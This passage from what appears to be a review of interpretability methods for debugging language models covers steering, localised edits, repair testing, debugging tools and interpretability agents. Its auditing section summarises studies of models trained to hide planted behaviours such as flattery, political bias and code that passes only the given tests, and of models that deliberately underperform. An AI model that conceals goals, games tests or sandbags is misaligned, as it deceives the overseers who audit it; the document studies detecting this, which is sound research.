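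For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to ask a question, and used the probe's weights as a direction. Shifting the residual stream along this direction at the last prompt token turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Random directions at the same layers had no effect, but the researchers tested them with a milder version of the procedure. With that version, the trained direction changed 75% of the decisions in Phi-4 but only 12% to 20% in the other four models.

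The researchers then tried to make the correction permanent with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights. They trained two versions on the same corrections. One could change only the layers around the causal site, and the other could change all layers. The main measure came from an automated overseer that watched some of the agent's decisions and stepped in after mistakes. To pass, an edit had to halve both the number of interventions and the overseer's total workload. It could also lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

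| Model | Depth of causal site | Localised edit passed | Edit to all layers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The localised edit passed in 4 of 13 runs, compared with 9 of 13 for the edit to all layers. It was clearly better only in Qwen, where training all layers made the model drop too many legitimate questions. In gemma, the localised edit made the model act on every request, including all 100 ambiguous ones. Widening the edit showed that it had covered too few layers. Gemma couldn't learn the corrections at all with 3 layers, and with 8 to 12 it learned never to ask. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to ask only when the request was ambiguous. Zavattari and colleagues also wrote down two rules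 for predicting which models would suit a localised edit, but both failed on new models.

Steering, which changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, can be conditional. The researchers trained a second probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous. They shifted the stream only when this probe indicated a clear request and the first probe indicated that the model was about to ask. On three sets of 200 new requests, this cut Qwen's failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and lost only 2 to 4 of about 93 legitimate questions. In gemma, steering reduced the overseer's workload by 63%. A different direction, taken from prompts that told gemma always or never to ask, reduced it by 89% under the same condition. Choosing when to intervene seems to have mattered more than using the direction that best predicted the failure.

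Steering worked in both models where the researchers tried it, so it was more reliable than the localised edit. But two models is a small sample, and in Qwen the localised edit left the overseer less work than steering did. In Gemma, the edit to all layers also passed.

The second probe also ruled out training the models to recognise ambiguity better as a repair, except in Phi-4. In the other models, the activations indicated a clear request even when the model went on to ask a needless question. Changing this reading in Qwen and gemma almost never changed whether they asked. In Phi-4, needless questions came with less certain readings, so better recognition might help there.

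### When the location did help

Most of these tests check whether an edit changes the answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, also tested whether the change lasts. They fine-tuned selected components of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to replace facts, such as the sport an athlete plays, and compared two ways of selecting the components. The first selected those with the most effect on the output, according to causal tracing or attribution patching. The second selected the MLP layers that look up the fact. For athletes, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose rapidly. The selections contained equal numbers of parameters, and the researchers also tested random components for comparison.

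After edits to the lookup layers, the old answer was less likely to return when the researchers rephrased the question as multiple choice, or when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Edits chosen by their effect on the output often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that choosing components this way tends to select those that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Changing those components can leave the old fact in the model, where a different prompt may still retrieve it.

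These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, since many locations may pass an immediate test while only a few give a lasting repair. But getting such results requires more than searching for important components. Guo and colleagues could build on earlier research into how models recall facts about athletes, while an engineer with a new kind of misreading would first have to work out the mechanism. The critical components may also change during the repair, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against choosing them only once, before fine-tuning.

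None of these experiments had an independent record of where the facts were stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another only measures their agreement. It therefore introduces a test in which researchers choose the parameters that will store new information before the model learns it, so they know which parameters a method for removing that information should target.

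### Testing a repair

A repair should work on prompts that played no part in choosing it. The one-neuron edit that removed all 13 loops from Gemma 4 E2B did much worse on 96 new answers, where it fixed five of the six loops but caused three others, leaving four. The final edits to four Gemma 4 models did better, reducing loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new answers. But four of the six new prompts were paraphrases of the original ones, and all the loops occurred on those four. This is good evidence that the edits still work when the prompts are reworded, but weaker evidence that they help with other lists.

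The test should also let the model finish its answer. Park and Jo found that edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but 27% of the time when it was four tokens long. An edit meant to produce "trance" could produce "dance". About 98% of the answers in CounterFact, the standard benchmark, are a single token for LLaDA, so the benchmark hides most of this problem. The failures came from how the edits were fitted, not from their location. Park and Jo had fitted each edit with the whole answer blank, and it often stopped working once the model had filled in part of the answer. Fitting the edit on partly filled answers as well raised success on four-token answers to 73%, while extra fitting without them reached only 39%.

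Testing with longer answers can also show that an edit has replaced one failure with another. Lazaridis and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B up to 8,000 tokens for each of 48 answers to difficult prompts. Their edit reduced exact repetition from 24 answers to 10, but the number in which the model kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens rose from 6 to 26. A test that counted only exact repetition would have recorded a success, even though the number of answers that ended normally fell from 16 to 10.

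Standard benchmarks can miss side effects on tasks close to the original one. The two-neuron edit to E2B lowered scores on five benchmarks by at most 0.74 percentage points, but on new prompts asking for complete lists, the share of correct items the model included fell from 79.5% to 69.5%. An engineer who repairs the reading of "bank" should therefore test sentences about mortgages and other ambiguous words, as well as general ability. The damage also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that, with the same data and methods, models with more clearly separated representations lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

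To find out whether the chosen components matter, the engineer can apply the same kind of edit to an equal number of random ones. In Gemma 4 E4B, the selected edit left 2 loops in 96 new answers, while five random edits left an average of about 15. In the 26B mixture-of-experts model, disabling three selected experts left 6 loops, and disabling three random experts left about as many, so the reduction is no evidence that the researchers found the right experts. Wang and Veitch's results suggest a stricter comparison, in which the engineer also searches for the best possible edit at the random location.

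An edit to a located component can also be compared with a repair that doesn't use localisation. On 400 new prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, an edit to 100 neurons reduced the number of repetitive answers from 181 to 104. Training the model to prefer non-repetitive continuations reduced it to 0, although 113 of the 181 answers still ran out of tokens. The same training gave no net improvement in Gemma 4 E4B, where changing three neurons had worked well.

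Sometimes the weights need no repair. Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study agents that repeated a question after it was answered, which happened in 45% to 67% of cases across three models. The software around the agent had left the agent's first question out of the next prompt. When the researchers included that question, the repetition stopped in both models they retested.

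## Interactive tools and the agents that operate them

A script is a good way to test a hypothesis, but an engineer who has just seen a model misread "bank" may have many weak hypotheses or none. Writing a script for each hypothesis can take much longer than running the forward passes. In an interactive tool, the engineer can click on an attention head, see what it adds to the answer, switch it off and, if the answer doesn't change, move on to the next head.

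This speed also makes it easy to stop too soon. An engineer who tries 50 components on one prompt may well find one whose removal flips the answer, and can usually think of a reason why. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that plausible explanations can fail on broader or counterfactual data, and recommends checking them with ablation or patching and using more than one set of prompts. For the misreading of "bank", the engineer could write down the explanation at the end of the session and test it with a script on new fishing sentences.

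### A session in Transformer Debugger

In March 2024, OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, a browser-based tool for finding out why a model outputs one token instead of another. LM-Debugger shows only what the MLP blocks contribute, but Transformer Debugger also covers attention heads and sparse autoencoder features. The tool's documentation, as reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, links to videos of sessions using GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. A session with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" could run as follows.

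1. Choose the tokens. The user enters "John" as the target and "Mary" as the rival, so the tool looks for whatever separates their logits.
2. Rank the components. The tool identifies the heads, neurons or features that contribute most. It shows an automatically written description of what activates each one. The Name Mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, should be near the top.
3. Follow a connection. The user can ask why a head attends to "John" and trace the answer back to earlier components.
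4. Ablate one head. The tool runs the prompt again without it.
5. Compare the outputs. If the head mattered, the lead of "John" over "Mary" should shrink.

The last step can mislead on this task. Even removing all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small barely lowers the logit difference, because backup heads take over. A user who ablates one Name Mover and sees almost no change could wrongly rule it out.

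InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* quotes Jan Leike, one of the developers, calling the tool "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually". OpenAI designed it for small language models. The release includes code for running only GPT-2 models and their autoencoders, so it can't load the Gemma and Llama models in which Lepori and colleagues studied misreadings. Development seems to have stopped early. In spring 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed no code changes since June 2024, although OpenAI had not archived the project. circuit-tracer now offers similar exploration for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

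### Recording first and asking later

Transformer Debugger runs a trained model, while Comgra and iNNspector save values during training so the user can examine them later without retraining the network.

*Comgra* (Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues, 2024) presents a PyTorch library that displays saved tensors as a graph of their dependencies. The user can switch between training steps, between single inputs and averages, and between activations and gradients. To trace an unusually large value, the user selects the affected input and goes back through the graph, checking at each tensor whether that input still stands out from the rest of its batch. The earliest tensor where it does is probably where the anomaly began. Dietz and colleagues used Comgra on one of their own networks and found a bug that slowed learning without preventing it. They think they would probably have missed it without the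 tool.

iNNspector lets a developer move from an overview of several models down to single neurons. In one example from Spinner and colleagues, a developer can't get good results from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and generates new ones. The tool flags two layers with lopsided activations, and a histogram shows no negative values. The layer graph reveals why. The developer had mistakenly added a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

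Spinner and colleagues tested iNNspector with four people, two of whom had also helped define what the tool should do. Three specialised in deep learning and the fourth had less experience. They worked in sessions of about two hours with small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. The first task was to choose and improve an image classifier for a device with little computing power, and the second was to balance two training goals in an autoencoder. All four completed both tasks, in 22 to 40 minutes. The least experienced participant was the fastest but analysed the models in less depth.

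The third, optional task used the ReLU bug. The researchers provided the repaired network alongside the faulty one, which made the bug much easier to find. Participants found the difference between the two networks but didn't notice much improvement in the results.

The participants thought iNNspector saved time compared with their usual methods, but several found it complex, and one worried about seeing too much at once. The time savings were the participants' own estimates, since nobody did the same tasks with other tools. The researchers also helped when participants had questions. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people can use the interface, but weak evidence that it helps them find faults.

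### Agents that plan and run experiments

An AI agent can now operate many of these tools. Barez and colleagues describe agents that call probes, circuit searches, causal tracing and model editing as tools, choosing among them based on a user's question.

NDIF publishes a guide to NNsight for AI agents in the file `CLAUDE.md`, along with installable instructions for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. An agent that accesses modules in the wrong order gets an error message and can correct the code.

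Outdated instructions are more dangerous. An agent that followed NDIF's advice for version 0.6.2 while running 0.8.4 could edit only the first prompt in a batch but report a result for all of them.

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, sells a platform called Silico that includes a more autonomous agent. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes a "model neuroscientist" that plans and runs experiments, returns results and learns over time. The company says Silico can precisely debug a model's behaviour, check its internal representations for problems such as undertraining, and diagnose failures before they occur in production. The page gives no success rates or comparisons.

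Silico began as an internal tool at Goodfire, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with the company's chief technology officer. Businesses pay $1,000 per user per month for it, while a research project with Goodfire's staff can cost over a million dollars. Goodfire also plans special prices and grants for safety researchers.

It is difficult to tell whether an agent's explanation is right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies an agent that designs experiments to work out what each component of a circuit does. The agent seemed competitive with earlier analyses of the same circuits, but the researchers argue that this comparison has serious pitfalls. The language model's training data may describe a well-known circuit, and the published analysis may be incomplete, as the first accounts of many circuits are.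 The researchers propose a score based on how similarly components function, which doesn't require a published analysis.

Tigges and colleagues avoided the problem in another way, by testing whether their agents' descriptions of neurons could predict activations on other text. An engineer can test an agent's explanation of a failure the same way.

### Does access to the internals help?

Few controlled tests compare investigators who can access a model's internals with those who can only prompt it. Three studies from 2026 make this comparison with AI agents.

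In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour at the end of each run. The researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

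With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals, by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger training, these tools lowered success by about 4 points.

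Some tools produced false leads. One was meant to make the models more honest by adding a vector to their activations, but the models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent investigated these false reports, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent failed to use helpful evidence. When a model secretly wrote code that worked only for the given tests, the autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

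The comparison may underestimate how much an agent can learn from a model's internals. The best prompting tools generated new prompts to fit the agent's hypotheses, while most of the activation-reading tools used a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The task also differs from debugging a misreading of "bank", where the engineer already knows what the model does wrong and wants to know why.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled the available information more strictly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and others to give false reasons. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

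| Information added to the ten decisions | Accuracy, no training to explain | Accuracy, truthful reasons | Accuracy, false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

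When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best. Otherwise the best method was RelP, used here to score each fact by its estimated effect on the answer. RelP was also much better than the decisions alone for identifying which facts the rule used, scoring 78.4 out of 100 compared with 61.6. The logit lens, autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

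Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores each method gave the facts. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2.3% of the variation in the logit lens's. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it. Similarly, a lens might show "fishing" even if the model doesn't use that word to interpret "bank".

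Another agent then spent 25.5 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these methods, and gained only one or two percentage points over RelP. However, the models had 2 billion parameters and simple planted rules, and the investigating agent could not choose which decisions to see.

### Predicting what would change a real error

The study closest to ordinary debugging, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), used errors that nobody had planted. An agent looked for unexpected behaviour in models' answers, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. After the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong. Gemma had apparently relied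 on the parameter names instead of following the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a test. A second agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could call an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions for Gemma or Qwen3-8B. This held for predicting agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

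The tools improved some predictions, but misleading or incomplete outputs cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included a cause in only 0.6% of cases, so the agent had to guess the cause from concepts that appeared near each other.

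The tools themselves also make errors. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that current oracles make things up and give vague answers. Their new training method made oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* argues that, because of such faults and blind spots, researchers need to test the oracle as well as the model it reads.

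These results count against relying on activation readers alone, but they provide little evidence about ablation and patching. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because an agent that could intervene might approximate the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. *AuditBench* included steering but neither ablation nor patching of single components, and the agents in *Pando* received tool outputs but could not run their own experiments. Editing the prompt is also a strong alternative. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, a full investigation cost about $1 to $2 and gave causal evidence without examining the model's internals.

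There is less evidence about human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues mention two exercises from 2025 in which human teams investigated models with planted behaviours. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify which models were deliberately underperforming. These exercises are hard to repeat because the participants know the answer afterwards.

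### What a better test would need

A tool's output can improve an ideal investigator's predictions only if it contains information that the investigator didn't already have. Zhong and colleagues prove that

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I)

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer, given the prompt, the earlier answers and any explanation from the model. If I is 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), the gain can be at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. Real people and agents are not ideal investigators, so a tool might also help them by making existing information easier to use. A test has to separate these two benefits from the effect of simply spending more time on the problem.

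To test whether access to activations helps explain the misreading of "bank", researchers could give two groups of agents or people the same failed prompts, the same amount of time and the same number of forward passes. One group could only edit prompts, while the other could also read, ablate and patch activations. Both would lose access to the model before naming a cause and predicting which new sentences it would misread, so neither could run those sentences in advance. A third group could receive tool outputs from unrelated prompts, to check whether any improvement came from the information in the outputs.

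The researchers would also need to record how often each group confidently named a wrong cause and how long it spent on false leads. Some of the failures should be bugs that the researchers inserted at a known layer. An explanation that predicts new failures is useful, but the researchers can check whether an investigator found the right component only if they know where the bug is.
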